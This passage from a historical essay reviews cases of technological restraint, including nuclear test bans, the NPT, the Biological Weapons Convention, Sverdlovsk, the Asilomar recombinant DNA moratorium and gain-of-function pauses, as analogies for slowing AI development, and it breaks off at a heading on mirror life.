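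The blast threw up tons of pulverised coral, and the wind carried the radioactive dust east over inhabited islands. The Americans evacuated more than 200 Marshall Islanders, some of whom already had burns and were losing their hair. The dust also fell for hours on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. His Japanese doctors blamed radiation, while American officials blamed hepatitis from his blood transfusions.

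This disaster was tiny compared with the bombings of 1945, but it had more effect on arms control. Japanese inspectors found radioactive tuna in the markets, and within about a year and a half some 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" in testing. That was a much smaller request than handing the world's uranium to a new international authority, and people could see why it concerned them.

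Scientists then gave the public more reasons to care about fallout. Fallout contains strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium, so the strontium passed from grass to cows to milk and into children's bones. In St Louis, researchers and volunteers began collecting baby teeth in 1958, and in 1961 they published evidence that strontium-90 levels had risen in children born during the early years of hydrogen bomb testing. The chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing from more than 9,000 scientists, and women's groups marched with prams and asked whether milk was safe.

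Scientists could not settle how many people fallout would harm, because the extra dose to any one person was small and they disagreed about whether very low doses caused cancer at all. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission compared the risk with everyday risks that people accept without thinking. Critics answered that a small risk to everyone on Earth could still mean many thousands of deaths, and that nobody had asked those people whether they accepted it. Most of the public saw measurable traces of fallout in their own children's teeth as reason enough to oppose the tests.

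### The testing moratorium of 1958-61

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop if others did. The United States and Britain completed their own tests before stopping. The United States set off 77 devices that year, more than in any previous year. Meanwhile, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a worldwide network of monitoring stations could detect all but quite small explosions. From early November 1958, after two last Soviet tests, none of the three powers tested.

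This pause in testing, which historians call a moratorium, consisted of separate promises by the three governments, with no treaty behind them. The American promise initially ran for a year. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower loosened it, saying that the United States was free to test again but would give notice first.

The pause held for nearly three years while diplomats tried to turn it into a treaty banning all tests. The talks stalled over underground explosions. New data from Nevada showed that these were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought, and American physicists worked out that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a large cavity. The United States therefore insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, which Soviet leaders regarded as spying, so the two countries repeated their argument of 1946 on a smaller scale.

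Then relations got worse. The Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall in August 1961. France, which had not promised to stop testing, had also been setting off bombs. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with a long series that it had obviously been preparing for months, and in October it exploded the largest bomb ever made, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet test and atmospheric tests the following April. More nuclear explosions took place in 1962 than in any other year.

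American officials learned from the collapse of the testing moratorium to distrust informal promises, because a side that secretly prepares to resume testing can leave first and gain from it. But despite the Cold War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped tests they thought important for almost three years without penalties or inspectors, mostly because of public pressure over fallout.

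### Cuba and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. For thirteen days nuclear war was a real possibility. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the island, and American destroyers dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine, whose nuclear torpedo the destroyers' crews didn't know about. The next day Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to remove the missiles. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy later put the chance that the Soviets would have gone to war at between one in three and even.

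Both leaders mentioned arms control in the letters that ended the crisis, and Kennedy named a test ban as a priority. In June 1963 they agreed on a direct link between Washington and Moscow, the "hotline". Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished within eleven days. Their governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It bans nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water.

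The Option Space treats the Cuban missile crisis as a near miss that helped to build arms control step by step, from the hotline and the test ban to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first limits on missiles in 1972. The link is less direct than it looks, although the timing fits. The West had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and the United States and Britain proposed a draft of the partial treaty in August 1962, two months before the crisis. Khrushchev rejected it then because it allowed underground tests. After the crisis the two sides went back to arguing about a complete ban. The Soviets offered two or three inspections a year, the Americans asked for at least seven, and the talks made no progress for months.

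Khrushchev accepted a partial test ban only in July 1963. By then his alliance with China was falling apart, and he had reasons to want better relations with the West. Kennedy hoped that a treaty would make it harder for China to get the bomb, but China refused to sign and tested one in 1964.

The fallout campaigns probably contributed most to the content of the treaty. They explain why the great powers were negotiating about tests at all, and why the draft they had ready dealt with the tests that produced fallout. The crisis better explains why two leaders who had spent years blaming each other were ready to reach an agreement in 1963. Concern about fallout had already produced a draft, but Khrushchev turned it down. Without that concern, the crisis might have produced little more than the hotline. This is close to John Kingdon's idea of a policy window, in which an existing proposal can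 be adopted once the politics change.

But the treaty also passed because it required few concessions from either side. Each could detect atmospheric explosions from outside the other's territory, much as Fermi and Rabi had foreseen, so neither had to admit inspectors. Both already had thousands of weapons, so neither was asking the other to stay permanently behind. And both could keep improving their bombs by testing underground. Kennedy promised the American military a vigorous underground programme in return for its support, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. About two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty. As the fallout declined, so did much of the public pressure to stop testing.

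The test ban treaty was a great success as a public health measure but modest as arms control, and it did nothing to stop states from developing more capable weapons. It is therefore some evidence that restraint does not require a catastrophe, but little evidence that a near miss can produce a halt.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 Kennedy said he feared a world with fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers by the 1970s. China's nuclear test the following year made that fear more concrete. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on little, but neither wanted West Germany to have its own bomb. After years of talks, they and other states opened the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons for signature on 1 July 1968.

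The non-proliferation treaty lets the five countries that had exploded a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, but they must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and open their nuclear plants to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and in return they get help with peaceful uses. Any member can leave on three months' notice. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises an argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from limiting the number of nuclear-armed countries. The Soviets had seen Baruch's plan in 1946 as a way to lock in an American lead, but by 1968 they had their own lead over non-nuclear countries to protect.

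Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece against a similar treaty for AI, notes that there were five recognised nuclear powers when the non-proliferation treaty began and that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have since acquired the bomb. It credits American power more than the treaty with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, because allies such as Japan and South Korea trusted the United States to defend them and did not need bombs of their own. States without that protection, or with worse intentions, in its view built them anyway.

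The count is a little unfair to the treaty, because Israel had probably built its first bombs by 1967, before there was a treaty to sign, and Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. Of the roughly 190 countries that did join, only North Korea has built a bomb, and it announced in 2003 that it was leaving, three years before its first test. This record makes the treaty look more effective than it was, since a country that badly wants a bomb has good reason not to sign.

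Defenders of the treaty prefer to compare today's nine nuclear states with the twenty-five Kennedy warned of. This is also a weak comparison, because he was describing a danger and many of those countries might never have built a bomb anyway. Particular cases are better evidence. The argument that countries went without the bomb because America protected them fits West Germany and Japan well. It also fits South Korea and Taiwan, whose weapons programmes stopped in the 1970s and 1980s under heavy American pressure. It does not explain why neutral Sweden and Switzerland, which had seriously considered the bomb, joined the treaty. Nor does it explain South Africa, which built six bombs, took them apart as apartheid was ending and joined in 1991.

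The treaty and the alliances probably helped each other. A government that trusts its ally still wants to know whether its neighbour is cheating, and inspectors can tell it. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's declared plutonium did not match their measurements, but they could not make it stop its weapons programme. The treaty has been reasonably good at keeping undecided countries from building a bomb, but poor at stopping determined ones. It has been even less successful at getting the five original nuclear powers to disarm as they promised.

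### Arms control in late 2026

Some later agreements went much further than the test ban. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has around 12,000 now, because of treaties between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War. Most of those treaties have lapsed. New START, the last one to limit American and Russian long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, ending a series of agreed ceilings that began in 1972. China, which those ceilings never covered, has been expanding its arsenal quickly.

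The Non-Proliferation Treaty is under strain. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, a member of the treaty, because they did not trust inspections to keep it from getting a bomb. Free Beacon reports that an overwhelming majority of South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons, and that Japanese leaders openly discuss what part such weapons should play in Japan's defence. If the critics are right that alliances were the main reason more countries did not build nuclear weapons, doubts about American protection endanger the treaty more than anything in its text.

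The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. States agreed on a complete ban in 1996, but it has never taken effect because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and in October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would start testing again on an equal basis with others. The 1963 ban has lasted better. France and China never signed it, but France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974, and China did so after October 1980.

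## Biological weapons: given up without a disaster

In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without asking any other country to do the same. On 25 November President Nixon renounced "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate" and limited further research to defence. In February 1970 he also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things make. The country destroyed its entire stockpile over the next three years, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

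No disaster drove Nixon to give up biological weapons. Germ weapons had already caused one catastrophe, but American officials had concluded from it that the weapons were worth developing. During its war in China, Japan spread plague, cholera and other diseases among civilians, killing at least thousands of people and, by some estimates, hundreds of thousands. After 1945, the Americans gave the Japanese scientists immunity from prosecution in return for data they wanted for the American programme.

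### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

The American programme began in 1943. It had scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a production plant in Arkansas, and by the late 1960s it could make weapons from anthrax, tularaemia and several other diseases. In trials over the Pacific, they released live germs upwind of caged monkeys, and the results suggested that one aircraft could infect people across hundreds of square miles. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Nixon ended the programme just when 25 years of work had finally succeeded.

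Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for a review in spring 1969. Document summaries in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that he also wanted officials to stop using the term "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped two separate programmes together. Once officials treated the two separately, they could consider giving up biological weapons while keeping chemical ones. The National Security Council discussed the question on 18 November, a week before Nixon's announcement. Nixon called the study the first thorough review of the subject at presidential level, which suggests that the programme had grown for 25 years without any president looking hard at what it was for.

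The review found little military use for biological weapons. Germs take days to make anyone ill, so they can't stop an attack, and sunlight and shifting winds make their effects hard to predict. The military chiefs wanted to keep the option of retaliating in kind, but the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said he would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. In public, he warned of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics.

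Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, made a different argument to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague. He said that few countries could afford nuclear weapons, but a poor country could make germ weapons once somebody had shown that they worked. A superpower therefore had no interest in pioneering a cheap weapon of mass destruction. By his reasoning, the better American germ weapons became, the more the United States stood to lose if they spread. Meselson was warning of a harm that nobody had yet suffered, though his argument also appealed to the self-interest of a country that was ahead in nuclear weapons.

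### Dead sheep and tear gas

Smaller events help explain why the review took place in 1969. In March 1968 some 6,000 sheep died in Skull Valley, Utah, after a military aircraft sprayed nerve agent at the nearby Dugway Proving Ground. The Army paid the ranchers but would not accept the blame. Early in 1969 a television report on the subject led Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York State, to start asking questions. That spring he attacked an Army plan to carry old gas weapons across the country by train and sink them in the Atlantic. Laird asked for his review partly because of the many questions from Congress. In July, nerve agent leaked at an American base on Okinawa and injured about two dozen people.

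Critics at home and abroad were also attacking the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, told Kissinger that his delegation would face considerable difficulties there if the government did not settle its policy.

All of these complaints were about chemicals. Nixon kept tear gas, herbicides and a stock of lethal gas for retaliation, but gave up germ weapons, which had played no part in the sheep deaths. The protests brought the subject to his attention, but he seems to have chosen which weapon to give up on military grounds. It also suited him to offer his critics the easiest concession. He might have acted even if the sheep had not died, because Britain had proposed a treaty against germ weapons that summer and Washington needed to reply. Even if the sheep deaths were essential to his decision, they were far from a catastrophe.

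### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons because its diplomats thought it would be easier to agree on than a ban on gas. The Soviet Union insisted on banning both together until March 1971. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It had 189 members by 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026).

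Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types or in amounts that have no protective or peaceful justification. They also promise not to have weapons or equipment for delivering them. The Convention defines what it bans by purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but not a tonne of it. The Chemical Weapons Convention later took the same approach.

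The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspections of laboratories. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, as it had in the talks on nuclear testing. Inspections would also have been difficult, because the same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons, and staff can clean out a small plant in days. American officials did not press for inspections. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, so they reasoned that a treaty could restrain only other countries, and that even one without inspections was better than nothing.

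### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk leak

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made drugs and vaccines but secretly worked on weapons. The wider Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom worked on genetically engineering germs to resist antibiotics. Veterans of the programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The FBI may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued that double agents had fed Moscow false reports of a secret American germ programme. Nixon's renunciation was genuine, but the Soviets had no way to check it.

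In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies blamed a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city, but could not prove it. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented their version in the United States. Meselson, who had pressed for an investigation, and several colleagues found the contaminated meat explanation plausible but thought it needed more evidence.

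Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues visited the city in 1992 and 1993, and their paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that the Americans had been right. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families and an official list of 68 dead. They removed from the list three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added an unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths.

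They then mapped where each patient had probably been during the day in the first week of April. They could place 66 patients, living and dead, and 60 of them had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip that began on Monday 2 April. According to airport weather records, the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and very rarely for the rest of the month. Contaminated meat would not explain this pattern of deaths downwind of the laboratory. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram in total.

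Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy chief of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter. He thought hundreds of thousands of people could have died if the wind had blown towards the city, which seems too high. At a ceramics factory in the path of the spores, 1 to 2 per cent of the workers got anthrax, and the same rate across the whole city would mean 12,000 to 24,000 cases. That would still have been a catastrophe, so the leak was a near miss as well as a deadly accident.

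The outbreak did not lead to restraint. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* notes that the Soviet military hid the nature of the outbreak even from local health authorities, who might otherwise have saved more lives. Officials moved anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan, and the programme kept growing. Western governments learned its true size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

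In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, ordered an end to the programme. He had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the leak. That May, more than thirteen years after the leak and only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, a newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". The chairman of his own disarmament committee soon said he doubted that the infection had come from the facility.

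### Attempts at verification

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s, after disputes over Russian military laboratories and American drug companies. When PBS Frontline covered the Sverdlovsk leak, Western inspectors had still not entered Compound 19. The American government says that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

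In Iraq, inspectors with much stronger powers helped expose a biological weapons programme, but it took four years, even though the country had just lost a war. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave UN inspectors wide access to Iraqi sites. They noticed that Iraq had imported tonnes of material for growing bacteria and could not explain where it had gone. In 1995, Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons.

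Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol in 1995 that would have required declarations and allowed site visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 because it thought the protocol would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. That autumn, soon after the attacks of 11 September, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The deaths did not change the government's mind about inspections, and in December it tried to end the talks for good.

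The members started again in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. Its ninth session ended on 21 August 2026 with only a brief procedural report, while the main draft was still under revision (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)). The delegates made progress on a body to review new science but remained divided over export controls. By then they had five negotiating days left before the December deadline, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Members expect the group's recommendations at their next review conference in 2027.

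For now, members are supposed to exchange annual declarations, but many don't submit them. False accusations are therefore as hard to settle as real violations. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and its allies of breaking the Convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that he offered no documented proof.

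### Blinding lasers, and whether states gave up only what they did not want

States have banned another weapon before any army was known to have used it as intended. They agreed in Vienna in October 1995 to a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the idea in 1986, and the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned for it. By the time of the agreement, a Chinese company was already advertising such a laser and the United States was developing several.

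Governments readily agreed to ban blinding lasers because the ban covered so little and took almost nothing from them in battle. It forbids states to use or transfer these weapons, but not to make them. Armies kept the lasers they valued for measuring distances, guiding bombs and disabling an enemy's sensors, even if those lasers might blind someone by accident. It also helped that blindness is a horrible injury that is easy to imagine, and that no treatment can restore a burned retina.

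Nixon's decision also partly supports the sceptic's view that states give up only what they do not want. Nixon thought germs were nearly useless to a country with nuclear weapons, and he might have decided differently if the United States had lacked nuclear weapons. But the military chiefs wanted to keep the option, and the programme had just shown that its weapons worked. The American government had wanted germ weapons for 26 years before a review lasting a few months persuaded the president that it was better off without them. What a state wants can change when officials examine what a weapon would do and who else would get it, and in this case it changed without a disaster.

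The objection is more persuasive about the Soviet Union, which wanted germ weapons, signed the treaty and built them anyway. Foresight and self-interest can lead a state to stop on its own, but its promise does not bind a rival that disagrees and expects no inspectors. Even if the United States was wrong about Soviet compliance, its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A country that stopped developing frontier AI while a rival secretly continued might have no such protection.

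## Recombinant DNA: the scientists' moratorium of 1974-75 and its successors

Governments decided what to do about gas, nuclear weapons and germ weapons, but in July 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues around the world to stop some of their own experiments. Hardly anyone had done these experiments yet, and they had harmed nobody.

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Biologists cut the pieces with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs. Some of these enzymes leave loose ends that stick to any DNA cut with the same enzyme, so toad DNA will join to bacterial DNA. They then put the joined DNA into a bacterium, often on a small ring of DNA called a plasmid. The bacterium copies the plasmid when it divides, so there can be billions of copies by the next morning.

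Biologists usually used the bacterium *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. They feared that they might give it a gene for a toxin, for antibiotic resistance or for causing tumours, and that a laboratory worker might then swallow it. The bacteria could spread to other people or pass the gene to other germs. Swallowing some was quite possible. Donald Fredrickson, in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), recalls that many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs and moved cultures by sucking them up a tube, with only a cotton plug between the culture and their mouths. He directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during the later years of the controversy.

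### The experiment that Paul Berg put off

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry genes into animal cells. In June 1971 his graduate student Janet Mertz described the plans at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, was alarmed and telephoned Berg. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and Pollack did not want anyone to put its genes into an organism that could grow in people. He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg was a little annoyed but asked other scientists what they thought, and that autumn he put off the step that would have moved the virus genes into the bacterium *E. coli*.

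The limited evidence from humans was reassuring. SV40 had contaminated early batches of polio vaccine, so several million people had received it by accident. In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss tumour viruses. They knew of no sign that those people had more cancer than others, or different kinds, but they did not think this settled the question. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable for the sake of the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, replied that the dead could easily be people who had nothing to do with the research.

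That June, Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference in New Hampshire about an enzyme that made joining DNA much easier. With half a day of the meeting left, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. By then he had held back for more than two years, but other scientists were asking for plasmids so that they could do the kind of experiment he had given up. "I was really shocked," he told Time (*DOOMSDAY*).

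### The letter of July 1974

Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues (1974) published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in the journal *Science* on 26 July. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria a toxin or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They asked colleagues only to think carefully before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, and did not ask for limits on most other work.

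The moratorium was to last until scientists had better assessed the hazards or found ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. The signatories also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They could explain how harm might occur, since *E. coli* lives in people and swaps genes with bacteria that cause disease, but they had almost no data on how likely each step was.

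Some colleagues were irritated. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, wished the signatories had written "less pompously". Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent them a 16-page memorandum announcing a halt to some of his own work and arguing for tighter limits. Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone observed the moratorium. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this means only that no breach came to light.

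### Asilomar and the levels of containment

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, with 16 journalists present. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. There was little new evidence, but there was a new idea about safety. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, pressed the others to design bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that a leak would matter much less.

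On the third evening a law professor explained how the courts might treat a scientist whose experiment made somebody ill. This frightened the audience, and the organisers stayed up that night drafting a statement. The next morning a large majority agreed that work should go on with safeguards, ending the moratorium after seven months. Only four or five people, including Watson, voted against the statement as a whole.

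Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels:

| Level | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
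| Low | Cloning DNA from a frog | No sucking on pipettes; safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | Cloning DNA from a mammal or an animal virus | Gloves; air pressure that draws air inwards; weakened bacteria |
| High | Adding drug resistance to a very dangerous germ | Airlocks; showers on leaving; treated air and waste; thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

They thought that even the highest level of containment was not good enough for a small group of experiments, and asked scientists to continue the moratorium on these. The group included cloning DNA from the most dangerous germs, cloning genes for toxins, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

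An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the meeting, and on 23 June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, scientists had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals. The guidelines were not law, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that the NIH funded the great majority of the work and could withdraw its money.

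The NIH loosened its rules as evidence came in. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, experts concluded that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. Revised guidelines eased the containment rules from January 1979. A year later, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the NIH relaxed them again for some work with K-12, which scientists used in about 80 per cent of recombinant DNA studies. By 2015 the guidelines imposed few limits.

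### Objections and replies

Many critics objected that the scientists had made rules for themselves. In an open letter to the conference, the activist group Science for the People said that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone, and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Berg had chosen the guests, and nearly all of them had careers that depended on the outcome. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that several participants had noticed how readily people judged their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if the work had been his.

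Berg replies that the public trusted the scientists because they raised the alarm in front of reporters and against their own interests. This answers the suspicion of a cover-up well, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about who decided. Outsiders later got more of a say. Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up its own committee to check experiments at its universities, and the NIH added non-biologists to its advisory committee.

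The scientists also acted partly to avoid legislation, as both attendees and critics have said, and they seem to have succeeded. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Congress passed none of the twelve bills introduced between 1976 and 1979. Wright (1994), in *Molecular Politics*, treats even the reassessment of the risks as partly political, since it helped to defeat those bills. But a selfish motive can still produce sensible rules, and guidelines were much easier than a law to revise when the evidence changed.

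The organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg answers that these were far in the future and that the meeting had only three days to deal with experiments people were about to do. His answer is fair for human genes but less so for weapons, because the secret Soviet biological weapons programme would soon use genetic engineering. On the last day, a member of the Soviet delegation told the meeting that scientists could still be united in a politically divided world.

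The feared hazards never appeared. Berg writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments, with no documented harm to public health. Watson came to think the whole episode was a mistake. Grace replies that preparing for an unlikely accident can be reasonable if the accident would be bad enough. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better in 1974. The moratorium delayed a few kinds of experiment by seven months, so even a small chance of spreading a new disease probably justified it. The case for the years of strict containment that followed is less clear, because they were more burdensome and the evidence was increasingly reassuring.

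### Why the moratorium held

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds only six historical cases that somewhat resemble AI development, including Asilomar, and concludes that self-restraint by scientists is rare. It tends to happen when a field is small, respected scientists and journals support it, and governments look ready to step in. All of this was true in 1974. The signatories were among the best-known people in a young field, and they listed only a few experiments to pause, partly so that others would accept the list.

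Public funding also helped the moratorium hold. Scientists who depended on NIH money had reason not to upset the agency, even before it had rules on recombinant DNA. Because scientists earned their reputations by publishing, anyone who did a forbidden experiment would have had to disclose it to get credit.

Little commercial money depended on continuing the research. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium, but Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first big company in the field, until 1976. Companies later followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, and Grace reports that they were stricter than most universities. But following safety rules while selling a product is much easier than giving up the product. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) contrasts Asilomar with the proposed slowdown in AI, arguing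 that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may.

### Heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting child can pass the change on. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. Many people wanted another Asilomar, but Victor McElheny, who had covered the 1975 meeting as a reporter, was more wary. In *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (McElheny, 2015), he thought the trouble around that meeting should warn people not to let irrationality derail the new debate.

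Berg and David Baltimore, who had also signed the 1974 letter, were among the scientists who discouraged heritable gene editing in 2015. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington, chaired by Baltimore, said it would be irresponsible to make babies this way until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. Scientists could still edit embryos for research.

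In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to infect cells, although doctors already had safer ways to protect the babies of fathers with HIV. A third child with an edited genome was born later. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and found that he and his colleagues had forged ethics papers.

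Several American scientists knew what He Jiankui intended. Some objected in private, as Pollack had with Berg, but none made his plans public in time. Berg had been willing to listen, but He wanted to be first, and one determined person can break a voluntary norm that has survived a lot of grumbling.

The consensus against heritable editing survived the experiment. Other scientists condemned it, China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, and for years nobody else announced the birth of an edited baby. In 2019 Berg joined a call for a global moratorium on making such babies, but governments never agreed on one. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money for work on embryo editing, so any future restraint will have to withstand commercial pressure that Berg's colleagues did not face in 1974.

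### The pause on gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter viruses in ways that may make them spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to learn which natural strains to worry about. In 2011 two teams showed that they could make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting about a year.

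The American government went further in October 2014, when it stopped funding new studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It also asked researchers with current grants or private money to stop voluntarily. That summer, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox had turned up in a government storeroom. Nobody fell ill, and neither mistake involved gain-of-function work, but both made it harder to believe that good laboratories do not have accidents.

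The funding pause affected about twenty projects, and the NIH soon exempted roughly half of them. It ended in December 2017, when the government replaced it with a special review of risky proposals. The pause lasted much longer than the 1974-75 moratorium, but it applied only to researchers who wanted US government funding, and laboratories abroad could continue.

Covid-19, which killed millions of people, revived the argument and made people much more worried about gain-of-function research, even though they could not agree on whether the research had caused the pandemic. Some scientists and officials suspect that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, while others think it came from animals at a market. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another stop to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy.

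### The warning about mirror life

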